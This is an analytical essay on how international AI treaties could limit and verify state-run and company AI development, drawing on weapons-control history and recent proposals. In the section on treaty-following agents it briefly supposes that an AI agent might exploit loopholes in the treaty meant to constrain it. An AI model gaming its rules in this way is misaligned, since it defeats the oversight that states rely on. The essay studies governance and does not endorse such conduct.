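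The most serious difference may be that a model's weights can be copied. If two of the ink company's 12 tons of thiodiglycol go missing, the books don't balance and an inspector can ask where the two tons went. If someone steals or secretly shares a copy of a model's weights, the company still has the original, so nothing is missing. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity but would have no way to count copies, so a treaty would have a much better chance of limiting what companies train than of controlling who has a model afterwards.

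## Whether a treaty can hold a state-run programme

If the army data centre, rather than Bexley, trains the next model, the government can obey a treaty limit just by giving an order, and it is directly responsible for any violation. But it can also classify the whole programme, turn inspectors away and make it a crime for engineers to talk about it, and no domestic regulator has much power to stop it.

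President Nixon gave an order of this kind in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973, before any treaty required it to. Nixon gave up little, though, because the country had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological ones were useful. A president who thought the next AI model could win a war would find such an order much harder to give.

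Despite Nixon's order, a CIA official kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and the public learned of it only in 1975. A copy of a model's weights would be at least as easy to keep, since it fits on a few drives.

### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows them to grow dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. It has never had its own inspectors. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia holds the veto it inherited from the Soviet Union.

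The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and violated it until the Soviet state collapsed. Shortly before the Convention took effect, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and medicines. It did make them, which gave its scientists an innocent reason to buy fermenters and work with deadly bacteria. Its institutes were also turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed about 30,000 people.

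Western governments had only hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Satellites could photograph the institutes but not what was growing inside them. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

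American and British experts toured several institutes in January 1991, after the staff had cleaned up. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visits to one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, before any outsider had entered the Russian military laboratories.

For AI, the civilian front is the most worrying part. Bexley would make an excellent front because it has an innocent reason to buy chips, and a single training run can produce both a hospital assistant and a tool for breaking into foreign networks. A treaty with stricter rules for state programmes than for companies would give a government a reason to put its programme inside a company. The physical scale of AI does help inspectors, however, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips that very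 few factories can make, whereas a fermenter fits in an ordinary building.

### Why the 2001 protocol failed

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required each party to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere.

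The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national-security information and companies' trade secrets at risk. The other governments did not go ahead without the Americans.

Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company may spend years breeding a microbe that produces large amounts of an antibiotic, and an inspector who swabbed a fermenter might take the microbe and grow more. Pfizer had already received Russian visitors at American sites in 1994, and the experience did not persuade the industry to accept routine visits. Chemical manufacturers had helped design their own inspections, but a chemical sample cannot reproduce. AI companies are more like the drug makers, because a visitor who copied a model's weights or training method would take most of what makes the model valuable.

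Besides the problem of trade secrets, the US government had secret biodefence projects to protect. The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it worked. So a treaty covering both companies and government laboratories had opponents in both, and each could cite the other's concerns. Several other countries also wanted looser export controls in return for their agreement.

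Mahley may have been right that a few visits would not have exposed a programme like Biopreparat, whose staff knew how to clear a laboratory of evidence. Supporters of the protocol reasonably answered that repeated visits would force a cheating state to keep up the deception for years and let more people in on the secret. Since the protocol never took effect, nobody knows how many states it would have deterred.

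### What nuclear inspectors could count

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, shows that military secrecy doesn't rule out inspections. It limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two countries allowed twelve types of inspection. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while a cover hid their design. Inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in each country and watched what left the gate. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and, with few exceptions, not to encrypt the signals from missile tests.

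The treaty was in force from 1994 to 2009, and the two sides carried out more than a thousand inspections under it. Each country let inspectors into some of its most secret sites because it got the same access in return.

Missiles were unusually well suited to inspection because they were large, few in number and impossible to copy digitally. A few hidden missiles would also have made little difference when each side had thousands of warheads. The margin for error could be far smaller in AI, where a single hidden training run might produce the model that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

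Access also lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Inspections under a later treaty, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then refused to let them resume. The United States could complain, but no court could issue a warrant for the inspections. New START expired in February 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has different rules for different countries. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. They promised not to transfer them to others and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Every other party promised never to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material, whether a ministry or a company owned it. The five voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, but their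 weapons programmes remain closed to it.

Inspections of the non-nuclear states have a mixed record. South Africa secretly dismantled six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and later opened its files. Inspectors compared its enrichment plant's production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that inspectors regularly visited. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, and learned of the undeclared work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA has since gained wider access to undeclared sites in countries that agree to it.

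An AI treaty on this pattern would appeal to Washington and Beijing because both could claim the privileged position. It might keep dangerous models from spreading to other countries, but it would leave the two most important national programmes unchecked, and other countries would have good reason to resent it. START I is a better precedent for restraining the United States and China because it gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same duties.

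### How inspectors might check an AI programme

The buildings of a large AI programme are about as easy to see as a missile base, but it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine this problem, assuming that governments are deeply involved in AI and that a well-funded state is trying to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts about overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They write that inspectors must confirm both that the uses a state declares follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses.

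The readiness column below follows these two papers, while the comparison of sites is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Works better at | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Commercial sites, where permits and power contracts help explain the pictures | Yes, but only as a supplement |
| Counting and tracking chips | Commercial sites, because sales leave records | Counting is ready; chips that prove their own location need better security |
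| On-site inspections | Commercial sites, though a military site needs no warrant | Yes, if the government lets inspectors in |
| Checking what the chips compute | Commercial sites, because an army will guard its code more closely | No, most versions need years of research |
| Limiting the connections between chips | Either, since inspectors need not see any code | Nearly, with small changes to existing technology |
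| Interviews | Commercial sites, where staff can talk more freely | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Commercial sites, where reporting is less likely to be a crime | Yes, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Military sites, where a government may permit nothing else | Yes, with uncertain results |

A satellite can spot a huge building with cooling equipment and new power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. An army could put its chips under a mountain or beside a power station on a closed base. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, especially since a training run can be spread over many small sites.

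To start tracking chips, inspectors would visit each declared data centre, record its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips would be registered at the factory. This could begin at once, but it would work much less well for chips a state had already hidden, or in a country that makes its own. China could divert some domestic chips to the army before anyone counted them, unless foreign inspectors watched the factory gates as they once watched missile plants. Scher and Thiergart also describe locating chips roughly by having them answer signals from servers around the world and using the delay to work out how far away they are, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

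Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can add up what the chips have done. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a typical chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chip-hours needed for a forbidden run are:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

Bexley has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 160 million, the remaining 56 million are too few for a forbidden run. At the same rate, 112 million would be unaccounted for over 180 days, and Bexley could have spread a forbidden run over the whole period. The inspectors would then have to account for more of its work.

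Suppose the army has 40,000 chips at a site that inspectors can't enter. Those chips provide about 86 million chip-hours in 90 days, enough for a forbidden run even if Bexley accounts for every hour its own chips run. One closed site can therefore make careful inspection of every company in the country almost useless.

Confirming what the chips did is the hardest technical step. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on a small computing cluster that both countries trusted, and compare the results. Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips, or sensors could measure the chips' power use. The chips could also keep secure logs, which Baker and colleagues think would reveal the most, but a government would worry that a rival's supplier had built in a secret way to falsify them. Power readings alone are probably not enough, since Scher and Thiergart doubt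 that they could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise the training.

Limiting connections might suit an army better. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model's text answers are tiny. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. Those chips could still answer questions, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and keep watching them, but they could do this without reading the army's code or its questions. They could confirm that large-scale training was impractical at that site, but not what the army used its model for.

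If a treaty required safety tests, inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the model actually in use. Some chips can run an approved test in a sealed part of the machine, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They can also check that the tested weights match those in use. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a major government.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the least technical sources of evidence, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple to set up. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Thousands of Biopreparat employees kept quiet, but one defector exposed the programme. Engineers at a company often move to competitors, and California's law protects some who report dangers, but a soldier or cleared scientist could go to prison for telling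 foreign inspectors about a classified training run. A treaty could require each party to make such reports legal, but witnesses would have to trust their government to honour that promise.

Spies' main advantage at a military site is that they don't need the target government's permission. But a state might have to expose a source to convince other parties of what its spies found, and a country that already distrusted that state could dismiss the evidence as forged.

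Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get round verification methods based on chips, network devices and sensors. If those methods matured, each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful even if governments need an agreement soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. That makes sense for a company whose government orders it to cooperate. But governments will be least willing to give inspectors that access to a military programme, so verifying one depends most on the unfinished technology.

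A treaty could discourage secrecy by treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already take a similar approach and can treat such a refusal as a sign of something worse. Other parties would then not have to prove what happened inside the army's closed data centre, but they would still have to decide how to respond, which is difficult if the country that refused is the United States or China.

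### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has publicly accepted any of these checks. In September and November 2026 they reached much looser understandings, parts of which are recorded only in what officials told reporters.

| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments' lists of September outcomes | |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of September outcomes | |
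| Keeping AI under human control | China's November account, as something Xi said | |
| "Joint guardrails" | | Trump, speaking to reporters in November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television in November |

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, including a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House wording, which is nearly the same but schedules the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November.

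A larger mismatch concerned the technology's name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. The governments seem to have published separate accounts of what they had agreed, which is far less than a treaty text signed by both.

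U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, before the talks around the summit that Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described as the countries' first AI dialogue. The Chinese government called the Geneva talks "in-depth, professional and constructive". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think they stalled, and recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials this time. They want the talks to remain a modest exchange of good practice on matters such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, rather than become an arms-control negotiation. Such an exchange would be easier to sustain, but it would not limit either government's own programme.

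The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American laboratory's agent broke into Chinese hospitals by mistake, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese list also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

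A channel helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which they think show that regular meetings on a narrow subject can last. Those talks have lasted since 1998, but with interruptions. China cancelled them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel would be most valuable in the kind of crisis that might lead one side to close it.

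Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that he gave no details. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Both remarks could be sincere if by guardrails Trump meant a few narrow promises between the two governments, but nobody can hold him to those promises without knowing what they are.

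The military understanding is more specific, and rests on Bessent's account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of his 20 November interview with CNBC. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would require human involvement even when a drone selects a single truck as its target. That goes further than the Pentagon's directive, which requires only appropriate human judgment. The second rule might let the drone choose its target as long as a person had approved the wider operation.

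No written statement released after the talks contains either version, and Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was only a political statement, but each side could cite what the other had written.

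It would also be very hard to verify that a human took part in a military decision. The decision might take a few seconds in a command centre, and an officer who approves every target a model suggests is only formally involved. Counting chips would not help, because the same chips could run the model with or without the officer. Inspectors would need the command centre's records, which armies would probably guard even more closely than their training runs.

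## How proposed AI treaties deal with firms and states

Researchers have drafted far more detailed AI agreements than the US and Chinese governments have. Companies controlled almost all frontier AI development when these proposals appeared, but a treaty might last for decades, during which governments could take over the laboratories. A proposal is much more useful if its rules would still work after such a takeover, or after a government returned a state-run programme to private owners.

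### A draft to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. Under their draft, countries would stop all work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

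Each party promises not to carry out training runs above a set limit, and not to permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. This wording covers a ministry's laboratory as well as a private company, and it would still cover Bexley if the government bought it. The rules depend on how many operations a run uses:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
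| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The party reports the run beforehand, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A tighter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow for a new model.

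Without any inspection, people could keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number of operations that someone could perform with them is:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run really uses. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40 percent of that, the 16 chips together perform:

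16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that rate they would reach the two limits after:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which gives 7.3 days for a run that the government should have reported and two years for a banned one. On either set of assumptions, someone with a small hidden cluster could do the first kind of run but would need years to do the second.

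By the same calculation, Bexley's 100,000 chips would take only about seven hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the army's 40,000 would take about 17 hours. Monthly inspections of such large sites would be nearly useless, so the draft requires continuous checks wherever there are more than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

To make those checks possible, each party would have 120 days to find all such clusters, put them in declared facilities and register them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. The party would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from a new technical body. Companies could still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

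The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Each party would need an agency that could punish people for banned research, and laws to support it. In the United States, a president could order government scientists to stop, but a law against private research would face a First Amendment challenge if it stopped people from publishing their ideas. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional.

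### Military sites and the two-member council

The draft has no exemption for armies, but it allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, because Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring. On paper, even a secret programme would have to switch off its chips if the technical body decided that the available checks could not give enough assurance.

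In practice, the two most important AI programmes, those of the United States and China, could escape the agreement. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore block an order to switch off the Pentagon's chips. It could also block a surprise inspection of a suspected American site, because both members would have to approve it.

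*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its 15-member council could order an inspection by majority vote. That would restrain an American or Chinese state programme better, but it would give both governments a good reason not to sign.

Punishment depends on whether a company or a state breaks the rules. If Bexley secretly trained a model above the limit, its government would have to stop the training run, report it and penalise the company. If a ministry did the same, another party could demand an explanation within five days and then complain to the council, which could call for sanctions or make the state give up chips. But the council acts by consensus, so it could hardly punish either of its two founding members.

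In that situation, the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" without the council's approval. The party could hack into a suspected superintelligence project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, the party would have to try milder steps such as sanctions first. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but it is doubtful that a nuclear power would keep this promise after another country had bombed its data centres. The threat of such action might still deter cheating, though it would work more like Cold War deterrence than law enforcement.

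### Audits as a condition for going ahead

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only while public AI safety institutes judged the risk acceptable. The institutes would test each model during and after development, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

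Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to set the threshold. Their review of earlier proposals gives some idea of how hard it would be to agree on a threshold. The proposals include treaties by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and others, and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI. The times in the table assume the same speed and utilisation as before.

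| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | Time on Bexley's 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 25 seconds |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others; the ban in the superintelligence draft | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53; President Biden's cancelled order | 29 days |

The consequences of exceeding these thresholds range from a reporting requirement to a ban. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The conditional treaty would not exempt an international laboratory from the audits.

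Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have a treaty cover public and private developers, and both civilian and military models. Independent auditing would be difficult if a government took over a developer. A public safety institute is independent of Bexley while Bexley is a private company, but after a government takeover it would be auditing its own government. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, so its director might have to tell the president's own programme to stop. Foreign institutes could not easily check the audit, because the home institute might be the only one with the necessary access and security clearances.

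An international body could carry out some inspections instead, which Scholefield and colleagues suggest might reduce suspicion between states. This would be a useful extra for inspecting a private company, but it seems essential for a state-run programme.

### Nuclear models and the supply of chips

Belfield proposes copying two parts of the nuclear non-proliferation system. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor projects and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar its parties from exporting large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Governments could likewise prevent a company that broke domestic rules from acquiring enough chips for a frontier training run.

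The penalty would work on a ministry as well as on a company, since both need the same chips. It would also take effect fairly quickly, because new chips soon make older ones uncompetitive. Its link to trade may help too. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and have a means of enforcement.

Chip denial would do little to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and American allies make them. It would also become less effective against China as the Chinese chip industry grew. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because China is angry about existing export controls and the United States fears espionage. Such an agency might supervise a company in London well, but it would leave out one of the two largest national programmes.

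Critics have called the nuclear comparison mistaken because uranium is a physical material and AI is software. Belfield answers that frontier training needs enormous buildings, scarce chips and a lot of electricity, all of which inspectors can find. This is a good answer for training but not for copies of a finished model.

### A framework convention with later protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider starting with a less demanding agreement, called a framework convention. States first agree on broad aims and institutions, then add specific duties in later agreements called protocols. The ozone treaties developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later.

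Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend combining a broad scope with firm duties from the start on matters where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would also list the expected protocols at the start and set dates for negotiating them, to keep the later stages from drifting.

The design would let the parties negotiate a protocol on state-run programmes if several governments took over their laboratories. However, a protocol generally binds only the states that accept it, and a government that had just seized its laboratories to win a race would be unlikely to accept limits on them. It would be safer for the original convention to include the basic duty on state programmes, even if the inspection rules came later.

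### Agents built to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* addresses the last of the four decisions, how people use a model. It proposes that engineers build AI agents to carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on hospitals, for example, such an agent would refuse a ministry's instruction to disable 40 of them.

The proposal covers agents that states use and leaves those of private companies for later work. After a takeover, Bexley's own agents would therefore come under the rules when the ministry started using them. They would fall outside the rules again if the government sold the company and stopped using its agents.

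The paper also recommends treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. This rule would remove the home state's best defence in the hospital case, which was that nobody had chosen the targets. The neighbour would still have to verify that the ministry was using the agent it had shown to inspectors and had no unrestricted copy elsewhere. The agent might also find loopholes in the treaty, a danger the paper recognises. The arrangement would not stop the ministry from training a stronger model.

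The five proposals differ most in who would check a government that had become a developer:

| Proposal | Who has duties | Who checks | Who punishes | After a government takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft | States, for themselves and their companies | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese efforts | Home governments punish companies; the council or other parties act against states | The limits stay, but inspectors may lose access |
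| Conditional treaty | States | Public safety institutes and private auditors | States | The institute audits its own government |
| AI agency and chip agreement | States, and companies through domestic law | An international agency | States that export chips | Chip denial still works, unless the state can make its own |
| Framework convention | States that accept each protocol | Depends on the protocol | Depends on the protocol | The parties may need a new protocol |
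| Treaty-following AI | States that use the agents | Other parties, if they can examine the agents | Other states, through claims against the deploying state | The company's agents come under the rules when the state uses them |

### How a treaty ends

Only a government, not a company, can withdraw from a treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a treaty limiting AI training last five years, assuming that China and the NATO countries have joined and a few weaker AI powers have not. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

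An expiry date makes a treaty easier to join, but it also gives developers a date to prepare for. A company that expected the treaty's limit on training to lapse could use the final year to buy chips and prepare a huge training run. A government with its own programme could do this even more easily, since it would also help decide whether to renew the treaty.

Finke would also let a party leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre, a party that gave notice at that point would be free of the limit at about the time the outsider was ready to train.

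The four-month notice period depends on that building time, so it would have to shrink if construction became faster. It could be longer if the parties could reliably detect or stop an outsider's project. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues are more worried about a country leaving. Their draft has no expiry date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. This is much safer for the other parties if the departing state complies. But a government leaving in order to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. If it kept 100,000 of them, it could exceed the treaty's old limit within seven hours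 of the notice period ending.

Earlier treaties give some grounds for concern about withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and UN sanctions did not end its programme. Scher and colleagues suggest that China and the United States could install switches in each other's data centres, so that each could permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make withdrawal much less useful, but each government would have to trust a rival with its most valuable computers.

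### When a party nationalizes its laboratories

Suppose Bexley's country joined the superintelligence draft while Bexley was a private company. Three years later, the government nationalizes Bexley and wants to move its chips to an army base.

The takeover would not release the country from the treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. People have predicted government control of AI since at least 2024, so the parties could hardly call it unforeseen. The duty would not change much either, since the draft bans oversized training runs by anyone.

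Enforcement would change more. The government would have to give 14 days' notice before moving the chips to the army base, so the other parties would know about the move. But if the chips stayed where they were, the change of owner might not appear in the register, because the draft does not list the owner among the required details. The government could then ask for the lighter access rules for sensitive sites, and the domestic agency that used to supervise Bexley would be supervising a ministry.

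The country's implementing law might also stop applying. If that law was written for companies that sell AI, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly is, it might not cover a state laboratory with no customers. Bexley's engineers could then exceed the limit without breaking domestic law, but their country would be violating the treaty.

Three additions to the treaty would help with these problems:

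- A party would give notice whenever the power to make any of the four decisions moved to someone else. Notice of a change in ownership alone would miss soft nationalization.
- A site would keep the level of inspection it had when the company was private, unless the other parties agreed to reduce it.
- Every party would pass an implementing law that covered public bodies as well as companies.

Governments would probably find the inspection rule hardest to accept, since one reason for taking over a laboratory is to keep its work secret. They could switch off the chips instead.

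A government that runs the only frontier laboratory can obey a treaty's limit by giving orders, so it may never pass a law. If it then sells the laboratory, the limit still binds the state, but the new owners have no legal duty to follow it. An AI treaty should therefore require each country to pass an implementing law when it joins, even if the state owns every laboratory at that point.

### Rivalry, better algorithms and domestic law

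Many researchers doubt that any of these treaties is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe the argument that competition between countries, different approaches to regulation and slow ratification make binding agreements unrealistic for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, for example, expect short-term progress to come from declarations and non-binding agreements, with different groups of countries joining different initiatives.

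The sceptics have been right so far. Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop AI development, and the vague "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November 2026 are very far from their draft. Scher and colleagues propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. They also think delay is harmful, because more chips spread around the world each year and governments may start building secret facilities.

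A technical objection applies even if governments agree. Algorithms improve, so developers need fewer operations to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls to a third each year. The run that takes 16 chips five years today would, after four years of such progress, need only 1/81 as many operations:

about 1,800 days ÷ 81 ≈ 22 days

Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. A treaty that limited only computing power would therefore become weaker every year, and might lose much of its value after a single discovery.

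The draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms and let the technical body lower the thresholds quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, and satellites would not detect them. The restriction is especially hard to enforce in a state programme, because a government can classify a discovery and use it for years, whereas company researchers change jobs and talk to one another.

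The draft also focuses on stopping new models and lets people keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research by themselves. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so inspectors might now also have to monitor how people use existing models. Monitoring use would be more intrusive and more difficult than measuring the size of a training run.

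Other proposals would start with domestic rules. Belfield would begin with national laws on risk assessments, security and data-centre reports. Governments would then align their rules before an international agency monitored them. He points out that the IAEA began work in 1957 but did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Scholefield and colleagues also think governments could already require security audits and make cloud companies identify their customers.

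Starting with domestic law is sensible, because a treaty needs officials who can recognise a large training run and laws that let them stop it. It is also easier to persuade one legislature than two rival powers. But the domestic rules now in force bind almost nobody except companies. If other countries copied these rules and a treaty relied on them, the system would be weakest when a government took over its country's AI laboratories. A domestic law meant to prepare for a treaty should cover the government's own training runs from the start.
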